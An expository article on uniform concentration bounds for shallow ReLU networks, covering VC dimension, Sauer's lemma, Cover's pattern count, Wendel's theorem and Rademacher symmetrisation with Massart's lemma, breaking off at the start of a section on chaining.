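# Uniform concentration bounds for shallow neural networks: VC dimension, Sauer's lemma, sphere covers and symmetrisation

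## What a uniform concentration bound is and why training requires one

A uniform concentration bound limits the largest gap between a function's average over n random samples and its true mean, across a whole class of functions, such as those given by every setting of a neural network's weights. An ordinary concentration inequality limits this gap for a single function. Machine learning needs the uniform bound because a training algorithm picks the weights using the same samples that enter the average.

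Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked when the relative frequencies of all events in a class converge uniformly to their probabilities. They answered by counting how many different subsets of a sample the events can pick out. Their examples included half-spaces, the kind of set on which a single neuron is active. They had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, but the proofs did not appear until 1971.

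### Networks, patterns and risks

A shallow network is a function with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x).

The input x is a vector of d numbers. Each hidden neuron j has a weight vector w_j of length d and an output weight a_j. The number m of hidden neurons is the width. The activation σ here is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), whose derivative is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. Neuron j is on at x if w_j·x ≥ 0, and it then outputs w_j·x. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Thus σ(w_j·x) = 1{w_j·x ≥ 0} (w_j·x), where the indicator 1{...} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

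The activation pattern of a neuron with weight vector w on n data points x_1, ..., x_n is the list of n zeros and ones showing which points activate it. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the pattern, so a proof about patterns can take w to be a unit vector.

Suppose the data are n independent draws from one unknown distribution. For a function g, let Pg be its true mean over that distribution and P_n g its average over the n samples. If g is the loss of a network on an example, say the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)² for a label y, then Pg is the true risk and P_n g the empirical risk, or training error. The uniform deviation of a class G of functions is

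sup over g in G of |P_n g − Pg|,

where the supremum is the maximum or, where no maximum exists, the least upper bound. A uniform concentration bound states that this quantity is at most some small ε with probability at least 1 − δ, once n is large enough.

### Hoeffding's inequality, and a neuron that defeats it

Take one neuron whose weights someone wrote down before seeing any data. Whether it is on at x_i is a coin flip with some fixed probability p, and the n flips are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states for exactly such zero-one variables, then gives

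Pr(|P_n g − Pg| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²), with g(x) = 1{w·x ≥ 0} and Pg = p.

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 1.3%. It does not depend on the dimension d or the shape of the data distribution.

The flips are independent when w is fixed before the samples are drawn. If w is a function of the samples, every indicator 1{w·x_i ≥ 0} depends on all n samples through w, and the inequality no longer applies. The deviation it was meant to bound can then be as large as is arithmetically possible.

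Suppose the input distribution has a density and is symmetric, so that x and −x are equally likely. Then every neuron with nonzero w is on for exactly half of all inputs. If d ≥ n, the n samples are linearly independent with probability one, so the equations w·x_i = 1 have a solution. One solution is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹1, where X is the matrix with the samples as rows and the final 1 is a vector of ones. This neuron is on for all n samples, so its empirical frequency is 1 while its true frequency is 1/2. The uniform deviation is therefore 1/2, the largest value it can take.

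For n = 100, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of such a gap at no more than 4 × 10⁻²² for a neuron picked before the sample is drawn, but the chance is 1 for a neuron picked afterwards. Both hold because each sample has its own bad neuron, which is almost certainly fine for the next sample.

Replacing 1 with −1 in the equation w·x_i = 1 for each point where the neuron should be off produces any other pattern. For the standard basis vectors, the i-th weight is just +1 if the neuron should be on at the i-th vector and −1 if it should be off. *Vapnik-Chevronenkis Theory* (Scott, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) points out that adding the zero vector gives d + 1 points that a classifier with an intercept can label in every possible way.

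We can find a bad neuron without a linear solver. For standard Gaussian inputs with n = 100 and d = 10,000, the sum w = x_1 + ... + x_n is one. Its product with x_i is ‖x_i‖², which is about 10,000, plus cross terms whose sum has a typical size of about 1,000. Gradient descent adds sums of this kind to a neuron's weights.

### What training does to independence

Gradient descent starts from weights that are independent of the data, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough at initialization. After one step, the weights depend on all n samples, and the inequality no longer applies directly. This problem arises even for a two-neuron ReLU network learning a linear function from Gaussian inputs, the setting of *When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026). The paper uses the same finite dataset in every iteration, so it proves a uniform concentration bound, which holds for all weights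 at once, and applies it at each step.

One way round this is to draw fresh data for every step, which restores independence. Tinaz and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of one-hidden-layer networks did so. But the dataset then grows with the number of steps, and the algorithm differs from the one people run. It would be an error to keep the same data, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of the T iterates and add up the failure probabilities, because the iterates were not fixed before the data was drawn and a different sample would have produced different ones.

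A uniform bound avoids the issue by covering every weight vector, including those that training never visits. This is more than the argument strictly needs, and the extra coverage requires more samples, but the argument doesn't have to describe how training produced the weights. *Empirical risk minimisation*, the practice of choosing the predictor with the smallest training error, is justified in the same way, as *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) explains for single half-spaces. Uniform bounds are also common in the theory of shallow networks. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) derives several uniform bounds from one lemma of this type, and *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses two guarantees, one uniform over the data sample and one over a random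 sample of neurons.

### Finite classes and the continuum

If the class is finite and fixed in advance, adding up failure probabilities is legitimate. Each member g violates Hoeffding's bound with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), and the probability that at least one of |G| members does so is at most the sum, 2|G| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the finite union bound, which Zhao proves in this way: the uniform deviation is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ as soon as

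n ≥ (ln(2|G|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class size, so searching over many more candidates takes relatively few extra samples. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound requires 1,060 samples for one neuron and 3,823 for a million candidate neurons.

If the weights are real-valued, |G| is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Storing each weight in finitely many bits makes the class finite. At 32 bits per weight, a neuron with d weights has at most 2^(32d) settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22d, so the formula gives a valid requirement proportional to d. But the constant reflects the storage format. Going to 64 bits doubles it, although the set of patterns the neuron can produce on n points hardly changes. A good argument should therefore count the patterns themselves.

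### The running example

One matrix will carry most of the proofs that follow. It comes out of the gradient of the empirical squared loss, (1/2n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)². By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights of neuron k is

(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) a_k 1{w_k·x_i ≥ 0} x_i.

Now write out f(x_i) as Σ_j a_j 1{w_j·x_i ≥ 0} (x_i·w_j). Every term in the product contains two indicators, for neurons k and j, and two copies of x_i. Collecting them turns the gradient into

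a_k Σ_j a_j M(w_k, w_j) w_j − a_k (1/n) Σ_i y_i 1{w_k·x_i ≥ 0} x_i,

with

M(w, w') = (1/n) Σ_i 1{w·x_i ≥ 0} 1{w'·x_i ≥ 0} x_i x_iᵀ.

Here x_i x_iᵀ is the d × d matrix of products of the coordinates of x_i, so M(w, w') is a second-moment matrix that includes only the samples on which both neurons are on. If the labels are linear, y = θ·x for some vector θ, the last term of the gradient equals a_k M(w_k, w_k) θ, and the gradient depends on the data only through M. If M is close to its mean for every pair of directions, the gradient that training follows is close to the gradient of the true risk, whatever the weights are.

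Tinaz and colleagues derive a sharper bound from the same matrix. Their network is a_1σ(w_1·x) − a_2σ(w_2·x) with positive a_1 and a_2, and it fits the target exactly when a_1w_1 = θ and a_2w_2 = −θ. They split the target as θ·x = σ(θ·x) − σ(−θ·x), compare each neuron with its matching half, and write each difference as an integral of indicators along the line from a_1w_1 to θ or from a_2w_2 to −θ. If M deviates from its mean by at most δ everywhere, the error in the gradient for w_1 is then at most a_1δ(‖a_1w_1 − θ‖ + ‖a_2w_2 + θ‖). Because this bound vanishes at the solution, they can prove exact convergence, whereas a fixed error level would have allowed gradient descent to stall at some distance from θ.

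We measure deviations in the operator norm ‖A‖, which for a symmetric matrix A is the largest value of |uᵀAu| over unit vectors u. Since uᵀM(w, w')u is the average of 1{w·x_i ≥ 0} 1{w'·x_i ≥ 0} (u·x_i)² over i, we must bound the deviation uniformly over functions with three unit vectors w, w' and u as parameters. These functions can jump as w or w' varies, but they change smoothly with u.

The indicators make M a discontinuous function of w. A small turn of w usually leaves M unchanged, but if the boundary w·x = 0 crosses a sample x_i on which the other neuron is on, M jumps by x_i x_iᵀ/n, however small the turn. For standard Gaussian inputs, this matrix has norm about d/n. A fine grid of weight vectors therefore does not by itself control M at weights between the grid points. However, n samples admit only finitely many patterns of indicator values, and a proof can count them.

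The *directions* u require a finite approximation of the sphere rather than a counting argument, because (u·x)² takes a continuum of values. Two unit vectors at distance ε give values of uᵀAu that differ by at most 2ε‖A‖, so it is enough to check a finite set of directions that comes close to every point of the sphere. The bound has to cover all directions even when the neuron is chosen in advance. For standard Gaussian inputs, the mean of M(w, w) is half the identity matrix. If n < d, the matrix M(w, w) has rank at most n, so some unit vector u gives uᵀM(w, w)u = 0, whereas the mean is 1/2.

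### Variables without a bound

Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded variables, and (u·x)² is unbounded when x is Gaussian. Two standard classes of random variables take over. A variable X is sub-Gaussian if, for some constant K and all t > 0,

Pr(|X| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/K²).

Vaswani's *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML* lists conditions that are equivalent up to constant factors in K. One is that the p-th root of E|X|^p grows no faster than K√p. Another, for variables with mean zero, is that E exp(λX) ≤ exp(K²λ²) for every λ. Gaussian and bounded variables satisfy these conditions.

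A sub-exponential variable has the heavier tail 2 exp(−t/K). Squares of sub-Gaussian variables belong here, because X² exceeds t exactly when |X| exceeds √t, and putting √t into the sub-Gaussian tail leaves t without its square. For use in proofs, Tinaz and colleagues define the class with two parameters, σ² and b (this σ is a scale, not the activation), by the condition

E exp(λ(X − EX)) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for all |λ| ≤ 1/b.

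The square of a standard Gaussian satisfies it with σ² = 4 and b = 4. For the average of n independent mean-zero variables of this type, Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding s by

2 exp(−(n/2) min(s²/σ², s/b)).

Deviations s below σ²/b are as rare as for a Gaussian. Above σ²/b, the exponent grows only linearly in s, which matters when summing failure probabilities over exponentially many directions.

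### The order of work

A proof for M, or for a similar quantity, usually begins by writing the uniform deviation as a supremum over an explicit class of functions, keeping indicators and directions separate. It then uses Sauer's lemma to show that the number of activation patterns grows only polynomially in n for fixed d. This count can't be applied directly, because two neurons with the same pattern on the sample can have different true means. Symmetrisation solves this by replacing the unknown mean with random signs on the samples, so that only behaviour on the sample matters. The proof then covers the sphere of directions u by a finite set and controls the tails of (u·x)², for instance by treating very large values separately. Finally, it converts the bound on M into a statement about the network, such as the accuracy of its gradient or the gap between its training and test error.

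## Counting the activation patterns a neuron can produce

There are 2^n conceivable activation patterns on n data points, and a neuron can produce all of them if the points are linearly independent. When n is much larger than the number of weights d, the neuron can produce only a tiny fraction of them, because the number it can produce then grows like a power of n instead of exponentially. In *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025) explain that when the number of patterns grows polynomially for a class of functions, training errors converge uniformly to true errors, but the class cannot closely approximate most of the possible labellings of a large dataset.

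### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class of zero-one functions, such as the indicators 1{w·x ≥ 0} for all weight vectors w, has a growth function Π(n), which is the largest number of distinct patterns the class produces on any n points. The class *shatters* a set of n points if it produces all 2^n patterns on them, and its VC dimension V is the size of the largest set it shatters. If it shatters sets of every size, V is infinite.

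To prove that the VC dimension is V, one must therefore prove a lower and an upper bound. A single shattered set of V points proves the lower bound, even if the class fails to shatter many other sets of that size. The upper bound requires showing that the class shatters no set of V + 1 points. For example, closed intervals on the real line shatter two points but never three, since no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one. Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension. Scott and colleagues show this by placing any number of points on a circle and taking the polygon whose corners are the points labelled 1, which contains none of the other points.

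### Half-spaces with and without a bias

A neuron without a bias is on when its input lies in a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. These half-spaces have VC dimension d, where d is the input dimension. The lower bound holds because they shatter the d standard basis vectors.

For the upper bound, any d + 1 points x_1, ..., x_{d+1} are linearly dependent, so there are numbers γ_1, ..., γ_{d+1}, not all zero, with Σ_i γ_i x_i = 0. We can assume at least one γ_i is negative, flipping all the signs if necessary. Then no neuron is on at exactly the points where γ_i ≥ 0. If w were such a neuron, each term γ_i (w·x_i) would be at least zero when γ_i ≥ 0, and positive when γ_i < 0 because both factors would be negative. The sum of these terms would then be positive, but it equals w·(Σ_i γ_i x_i) = 0.

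A neuron with a bias b is on where w·x + b ≥ 0. Appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every input turns it into a neuron without a bias in d + 1 dimensions, with weight vector (w, b), so its VC dimension is at most d + 1. It is exactly d + 1, because the neuron shatters the set consisting of the origin and the d standard basis vectors. Kupavskii (2020), in *The VC-dimension of k-vertex d-polytopes*, calls this result essentially equivalent to Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 points in d dimensions split into two groups with overlapping convex hulls. A half-space that contains one group contains its hull, so it also contains at least one point of the other group. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) has separate bounds for half-spaces in general (d + 1) and for those whose boundary passes through the origin (d).

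The smallest interesting case is three points in the plane and a neuron without a bias. Let x_1 point east, x_2 north, and x_3 = x_1 + x_2 northeast. The neuron is on at a point when w is within 90° of it. When w points northeast, the neuron is on at all three points (111). As w turns anticlockwise, x_1 switches off past north (011), x_3 switches off past northwest (010), and x_2 switches off past west (000). Then x_1 switches on past south (100), x_3 switches on past southeast (101), and x_2 switches on past east, which returns the neuron to 111. The neuron therefore produces six of the eight possible patterns. The proof above excludes the other two, 110 and 001, because x_1 + x_2 − x_3 = 0.

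### Sauer's lemma

Sauer's lemma turns the VC dimension into a bound on the growth function at every sample size. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. A class of finite VC dimension V satisfies, for all n,

Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, V).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a bound of this kind in 1971 for their work in statistics. Norbert Sauer, working in combinatorics, and Saharon Shelah, working in model theory, published it independently in 1972. Shelah also credited Micha Perles, and some authors name the lemma after Sauer, Shelah and Perles.

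The proof below uses the shifting argument from Scott and colleagues. The patterns that the class produces on x_1, ..., x_n form the rows of a table with n columns. The procedure goes through the columns one at a time and changes each 1 to a 0, unless the table already contains the resulting row. It keeps cycling through the columns until nothing changes, and it must stop because every change removes a 1.

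In the six-pattern example, the step for the first column changes only 101, which becomes 001. The step for the second column changes 111 to 101, which is no longer in the table after the first step. The step for the third column changes nothing, and neither does another round. The final table is 000, 100, 010, 001, 101, 011.

Shifting a column keeps the number of distinct rows the same, because a changed row never equals an existing one, and two rows that both change still differ in another column.

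A shift also cannot create a new shattered set of columns. Suppose the table shatters a set I of columns after a shift in column i. If i is not in I, the shift did not change the entries in I, so the old table shattered I too. If i is in I, take any combination of zeros and ones on the rest of I. The new table has a row with that combination and a 1 in column i. Shifts only turn ones into zeros, so this row was also in the old table, and it kept its 1 because the old table already had the same row with a 0 in column i. The old table therefore contained every combination with both a 0 and a 1 in column i, so it shattered I.

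In the final table, changing any 1 to a 0 gives another row of the table. So if a row has k ones, the table contains all 2^k rows obtained by keeping or changing each of them, and it shatters those k columns. The original table also shattered them, so k ≤ V. Every row of the final table therefore has at most V ones, so the table has at most C(n, 0) + ... + C(n, V) rows, which proves the lemma.

Sauer's lemma gives the best bound that holds for every class of VC dimension V, because the class of all patterns with at most V ones attains equality. Some classes produce fewer patterns than the bound. In the example, V = 2 and n = 3, so the bound is seven, and the neuron produces six.

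The sum is awkward to use in a proof, so most authors replace it by a closed form. For n ≥ V the ratio V/n is at most 1, and hence (V/n)^V ≤ (V/n)^i for every i ≤ V. Multiplying the sum by (V/n)^V gives

(V/n)^V Σ_{i≤V} C(n, i) ≤ Σ_{i≤n} C(n, i) (V/n)^i = (1 + V/n)^n ≤ e^V,

where the equality is the binomial theorem. Dividing by (V/n)^V leaves Π(n) ≤ (en/V)^V.

### The exact count for points in general position

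For half-spaces through the origin, an exact formula replaces the inequality. Points are in *general position* if every d of them are linearly independent, which holds with probability one for independent draws from a density. A neuron without a bias then produces exactly

R(n, d) = 2 [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + ... + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

patterns on n points, wherever the points lie. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the formula to Steiner, who handled two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who proved the general case later in the century. Cover brought it into pattern recognition in 1965, and machine learning usually names it after him.

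To prove it, look at the space of weight vectors instead of the space of inputs. Each data point x_i defines a hyperplane there, consisting of the w with w·x_i = 0. The n hyperplanes cut the space into regions, and each region is the set of weight vectors with one particular pattern. (A nonzero w lying on some of the hyperplanes adds nothing new. A small turn makes those products positive and leaves the other signs alone.)

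Now add a point x_{n+1}. Its hyperplane cuts some of the R(n, d) regions in two and misses the rest. The cuts divide the new hyperplane into pieces, one for each region it passes through. But the new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the n old hyperplanes divide into R(n, d − 1) pieces. Therefore

R(n + 1, d) = R(n, d) + R(n, d − 1).

One point allows two patterns, as does any number of nonzero points on a line, so R(1, d) = R(n, 1) = 2. The formula gives these starting values, and it satisfies the recurrence because C(n, k) = C(n − 1, k) + C(n − 1, k − 1).

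For three points in the plane, the formula gives 2(1 + 2) = 6, which is the number of wedges formed when three lines through the origin cut the plane. The table compares the counts for a neuron without a bias, whose VC dimension is d.

| Count | n = 3, d = 2 | n = 20, d = 10 | n = 1,000, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable patterns, 2^n | 8 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
| Closed form, (en/d)^d | 16.6 | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
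| Sauer's sum | 7 | 616,666 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Exact count, R(n, d) | 6 | 524,288 | 5.3 × 10²¹ |

At n = 1,000 and d = 10, the closed form is about 400 times the exact count. Sauer's sum accounts for a factor of 50, because it grows like n^d while the exact count grows like n^(d−1). Simplifying the sum to the closed form adds another factor of 8. But a union bound depends only on the natural logarithm of the count, which is 50.0 for the exact count, 56.1 for the closed form and 693 for all conceivable patterns. The exact count therefore reduces the logarithm by about a tenth, and few proofs use it.

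The closed form exceeds 2^n in the first two columns, so it is not a useful bound there. It falls below 2^n only when n is more than about 3.05 V.

### Random points on one side of a hyperplane

J. G. Wendel used the same formula in 1962 to find the probability that n random points all lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. Suppose the points are independent draws from a density that is symmetric about the origin. One can draw such a sample in two stages, by first choosing n lines through the origin with a point x_i on each, and then tossing a fair coin for each i to decide between x_i and −x_i. All 2^n outcomes of the coins are equally likely. An outcome puts every point on the positive side of some w exactly when its signs match a pattern that a neuron can produce on x_1, ..., x_n. There are R(n, d) of those, so the probability is

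R(n, d) / 2^n = 2^(1−n) [C(n − 1, 0) + ... + C(n − 1, d − 1)].

This is also the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin show at most d − 1 heads. When n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so "at most d − 1 heads" means fewer heads than tails. An odd number of tosses cannot tie, so by symmetry the probability is exactly 1/2.

If all the samples lie on one side of a hyperplane, some neuron is on at every one of them and the uniform deviation is 1/2. The opening section described this failure for n ≤ d. By Wendel's result, it still occurs with probability 1/2 for n = 2d samples from a symmetric density, so no valid bound at that sample size can guarantee a deviation below 1/2 with probability greater than 1/2.

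In ten dimensions, the probability that some neuron is on for every sample is 50% at 20 samples, 3.1% at 30 and 0.05% at 40. In high dimensions, this probability falls over a range of n that is small compared with n itself. For d = 100, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* uses a normal approximation that gives about 93% at n = 180 and about 9% at n = 220. Passing n = 2d excludes only the most extreme failure. A neuron that is on for 90% of the samples but only half of the population can still exist when n is well above 2d.

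The threshold n = 2d also appears when a trained network has to recover a linear function. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) studies shallow ReLU networks with an added linear term. The labels are noiseless values of a linear function of Gaussian inputs, and the network is the exact fit with the smallest weights. Above n = 2d, it recovers the linear function with high probability. Between n = d and n = 2d, ordinary linear regression still recovers the function, but the network fails with high probability for every linear target that is nonnegative on all the samples. A ReLU neuron that is on at every sample equals a linear function there, so both fit the data equally well. They differ on new inputs because the neuron outputs 0 on the half of the space where the linear function is negative.

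### Two neurons, and k neurons

The matrix M(w, w') includes only the samples in the intersection of two half-spaces, one for each neuron. Each pair of single-neuron patterns determines one pattern for the intersection, so n points admit at most Π(n)² intersection patterns. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, this bound is 2.8 × 10⁴³. Squaring the count only doubles its natural logarithm, from 50 to 100.

The VC dimension of these intersections is still of order d. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* proves this in a few lines by squaring Sauer's bound. Let V be the VC dimension of a single half-space, and suppose the intersections shatter m ≥ V points. Then

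2^m ≤ (em/V)^(2V).

Taking the V-th root and writing t = m/V turns this into 2^t ≤ (et)². The left side grows exponentially and the right side only quadratically, so t is bounded. The paper does not specify the constant, but solving the inequality numerically gives t < 9.4. Intersections of two half-spaces through the origin therefore have VC dimension below 9.4d.

A proof that needs only the number of patterns should use Π(n)² directly. Bounding this number through the VC dimension requires applying Sauer's lemma a second time, with V = 93 in the ten-dimensional example. The logarithm of the resulting bound is about 314, compared with 112 for the square of the closed form. The VC dimension is still useful when a later step uses a theorem that requires it.

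The same argument for k half-spaces leads to 2^t ≤ (et)^k, which allows t to be of order k log k. This gives the bound that Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth obtained in 1989, that intersections and unions of k half-spaces in d dimensions have VC dimension of order at most dk log k. For unions in the plane, they found the exact value, 2k + 1, which has no logarithm. Many researchers expected the logarithm to disappear in higher dimensions too. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa, 2018) reports that several papers in learning theory wrongly assumed a bound of order dk.

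The logarithmic factor cannot be removed in general. In 2007, Eisenstat and Angluin constructed abstract set systems for which it is necessary, and in 2009 Eisenstat extended this to systems of smaller VC dimension, according to *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* (2025). The question stayed open for half-spaces until Csikós and colleagues proved a lower bound of order dk log k for every d ≥ 4.

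The construction starts from a known family of about dk log k boxes in d/2 dimensions. For any subfamily, some set of at most k points hits every box outside the subfamily and no box in it. Each box with sides [x_i, x_i'] is then mapped to the single point (x_1, 1/x_1', x_2, 1/x_2', ...) in d dimensions. A query point q lies in the original box exactly when each coordinate of the new point is at most the matching coordinate of (q_1, 1/q_1, q_2, 1/q_2, ...), which means the new point lies in a box with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at that vector.

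The last step replaces corner boxes with half-spaces. Each axis is stretched until consecutive coordinate values differ by a factor of more than d. The half-space Σ_i x_i/b_i ≤ d then contains the same points of the construction as the corner box with upper limits b_i. For a point inside the box, each term is at most 1, so the sum is at most d, while for a point outside, some term exceeds d. Any subset of the dk log k points can therefore be picked out by a union of at most k half-spaces. Taking complements gives the same result for intersections.

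The extra factor of log k often doesn't matter for a union bound over patterns, because k half-spaces produce at most Π(n)^k patterns, and the logarithm of this bound is k times that for a single neuron. The factor enters when a proof converts this count into a VC dimension, and for a pair of neurons it is a constant.

### Choosing a count

Cover's count is the sharpest choice for neurons on data drawn from a density, and replacing d with d + 1 extends it to neurons with a bias. Sauer's lemma requires only the VC dimension, so it also applies to classes with no known exact formula, including those that come from other activations.

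Real data often lie in a subspace, and then a count on the actual data matrix can be far smaller than either. If the matrix has rank r, only the component of w within the span of the data affects the pattern, so Wang and colleagues bound the number of patterns by the same formula with r in place of d. (Under the convention w·x ≥ 0, a neuron whose weight vector is orthogonal to all the data is on at every point, which can add one more pattern.) For 1,000 points in general position in 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹³⁹ patterns. If the points span only a ten-dimensional subspace, it gives 5.3 × 10²¹. The paper mentions the example of 3 × 3 convolutional filters, where the rank is at most 9. Symmetrisation allows a proof to condition on the sample and then use such a data-dependent count.

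Errors with these formulas tend to come from ignoring their conditions. The bound (en/V)^V requires n ≥ V, which can easily fail in high-dimensional problems. With V = 100 and n = 10, it evaluates to about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁷, but a neuron with 100 weights can produce all 1,024 patterns on ten independent points. The weaker bound (n + 1)^V holds for every n ≥ 1, but for n ≤ V the total number of patterns, 2^n, is a tighter bound.

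Forgetting the bias is harder to notice. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, adding a bias raises the exact count from 5.3 × 10²¹ to 5.3 × 10²³. Sauer's sum with V = 10 is only 2.7 × 10²³, so a proof that uses it to bound the count for neurons with a bias relies on a false inequality. The closed form is 2.2 × 10²⁴, which is still above the exact count, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use "activation pattern" in a different sense. They fix the weights of a network and let the input vary. A pattern then lists which neurons are on, and each pattern that occurs corresponds to a region of input space. For one hidden layer of m neurons with biases in general position, the number of regions is C(m, 0) + ... + C(m, d). This has the form of Sauer's sum, with neurons in place of data points, but it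 measures the complexity of a single function. It doesn't limit the patterns that other weights could produce on the same data, so it can't replace the count over all weights that a uniform bound needs.

Weights and inputs can exchange roles because w·x is symmetric in them. In *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024) apply Cover's theorem to m random Gaussian neurons instead of n random data points. If m/d stays below 2 as the input dimension d grows, then with high probability some nonzero input turns off every neuron. If the ratio is below 3, some input leaves fewer than d neurons on, so the layer sends different inputs to the same output.

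## Symmetrisation with random signs and the size of the resulting bound

Neurons with the same pattern on the sample can have different true means, so a pattern count alone does not bound the uniform deviation. Symmetrisation removes the true mean Pg by first replacing it with the average over a second sample, then replacing the second sample with random signs.

### The inequality and its proof

Let s_1, ..., s_n be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and independent of the data. The *Rademacher complexity* of a class G is

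Rad(G) = E sup over g in G of |(1/n) Σ_i s_i g(x_i)|,

where the expectation is over both the signs and the samples. It measures how closely the best function in the class can follow pure noise. The symmetrisation inequality is

E sup |P_n g − Pg| ≤ 2 Rad(G).

To prove it, imagine a second sample x_1', ..., x_n', drawn independently from the same distribution, with average P_n'. Nobody collects this "ghost sample". Since its average has mean Pg,

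P_n g − Pg = E'(P_n g − P_n' g),

where E' averages over the ghost sample only.

The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. The supremum of an average is also at most the average of the suprema, because a different g may be the worst one for each ghost sample. Hence

E sup |P_n g − Pg| ≤ E sup |(1/n) Σ_i (g(x_i) − g(x_i'))|.

Now swap x_i and x_i' for any chosen set of indices i. The two points have the same distribution and are independent of everything else, so the swap leaves the right-hand side unchanged. But it also reverses the sign of the i-th difference. The right-hand side is therefore the same for every fixed list of signs placed in front of the differences, and it equals the average over random lists:

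E sup |(1/n) Σ_i s_i (g(x_i) − g(x_i'))|.

Finally, the triangle inequality splits this into one supremum for each sample. Both have expectation Rad(G), which gives the factor 2.

Now that Pg is gone, we can hold the data fixed, and the sum Σ_i s_i g(x_i) then depends on g only through the n numbers g(x_1), ..., g(x_n). For a neuron's indicator, these numbers are its activation pattern, so the supremum over infinitely many weight vectors becomes a maximum over at most Π(n) patterns. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) states symmetrisation for the complexity averaged over samples, because the left side of the inequality is also an average over samples, but it states the tools that bound the signed sum for any fixed sample.

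Vapnik and Chervonenkis also used a second sample in 1971, but they kept it to the end. They bounded the probability that the frequencies in the two samples differ by more than ε/2 for some event in the class, by fixing the 2n pooled points and shuffling them between the samples. This requires the count for 2n points and gives

Pr(uniform deviation > ε) ≤ 4 Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

The 1971 argument gives a high-probability bound directly, whereas random signs first give a bound on an expectation. But the 1971 argument depends on counting, while Rademacher complexity can also be bounded in other ways.

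Textbooks usually skip a gap in the double-sample argument. The event that some function in the class behaves differently on the two samples is a union over uncountably many functions, so it may not have a well-defined probability. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) proves that the probability exists whenever the function's value is jointly measurable in its parameters and input, as it is for neurons.

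### The maximum over finitely many patterns

*Massart's lemma* bounds the signed sum for a finite set. Let A contain N vectors a = (a_1, ..., a_n), each of length at most r. Then

E max over a in A of Σ_i s_i a_i ≤ r √(2 ln N).

The proof exponentiates, so that a sum can replace the maximum. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

exp(λ E max Σ_i s_i a_i) ≤ E exp(λ max Σ_i s_i a_i) ≤ Σ_{a in A} E exp(λ Σ_i s_i a_i).

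Since the signs are independent, each expectation on the right is a product of the factors (e^{λa_i} + e^{−λa_i})/2. Comparing power series shows that each factor is at most exp(λ²a_i²/2), so the whole sum is at most N exp(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E max ≤ (ln N)/λ + λr²/2, and λ = √(2 ln N)/r minimises this bound.

A pattern of zeros and ones has length at most √n. To allow for the absolute value, put each pattern and its negative into A, so that N = 2Π(n). After division by n, symmetrisation gives

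E sup |P_n g − Pg| ≤ 2 √(2 ln(2Π(n)) / n).

For a single threshold neuron without a bias in d = 20 dimensions, the closed form of Sauer's lemma gives Π(n) ≤ (en/20)²⁰. With this estimate for Π(n), the logarithm of 2Π(n) is 145 at n = 10,000, and the symmetrisation bound is 0.34. At n = 100,000 the logarithm is only 191, and the bound falls to 0.12. Cover's exact count would lower the bound at n = 10,000 to 0.33.

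Subtracting 1/2 from every indicator is simpler and reduces the bounds much more. It shifts P_n g and Pg equally, so the deviation doesn't change. But the vectors then have entries ±1/2 and length √n/2, which halves the bounds to 0.17 and 0.06.

The bad neuron from the opening section, w = x_1 + ... + x_n, gives a lower bound on the expected uniform deviation. For standard Gaussian inputs, w·x_i is ‖x_i‖² plus a Gaussian term of standard deviation about ‖x_i‖√n, so the neuron is on at its own samples with probability slightly above 1/2. The excess is about 0.4 √(d/n), or 0.018 at n = 10,000. The expected uniform deviation in the example therefore lies between 0.018 and 0.17. Part of this gap comes from constants, and part from the factor ln(n/V) inside the square root, where V is the VC dimension.

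### Chaining, and the disappearance of the logarithm

The bound from Massart's lemma does not depend on how similar the patterns are to each other. But neurons with similar weights usually have similar patterns, and therefore similar signed sums, and chaining uses this similarity.

Measure the distance between two functions on the sample by

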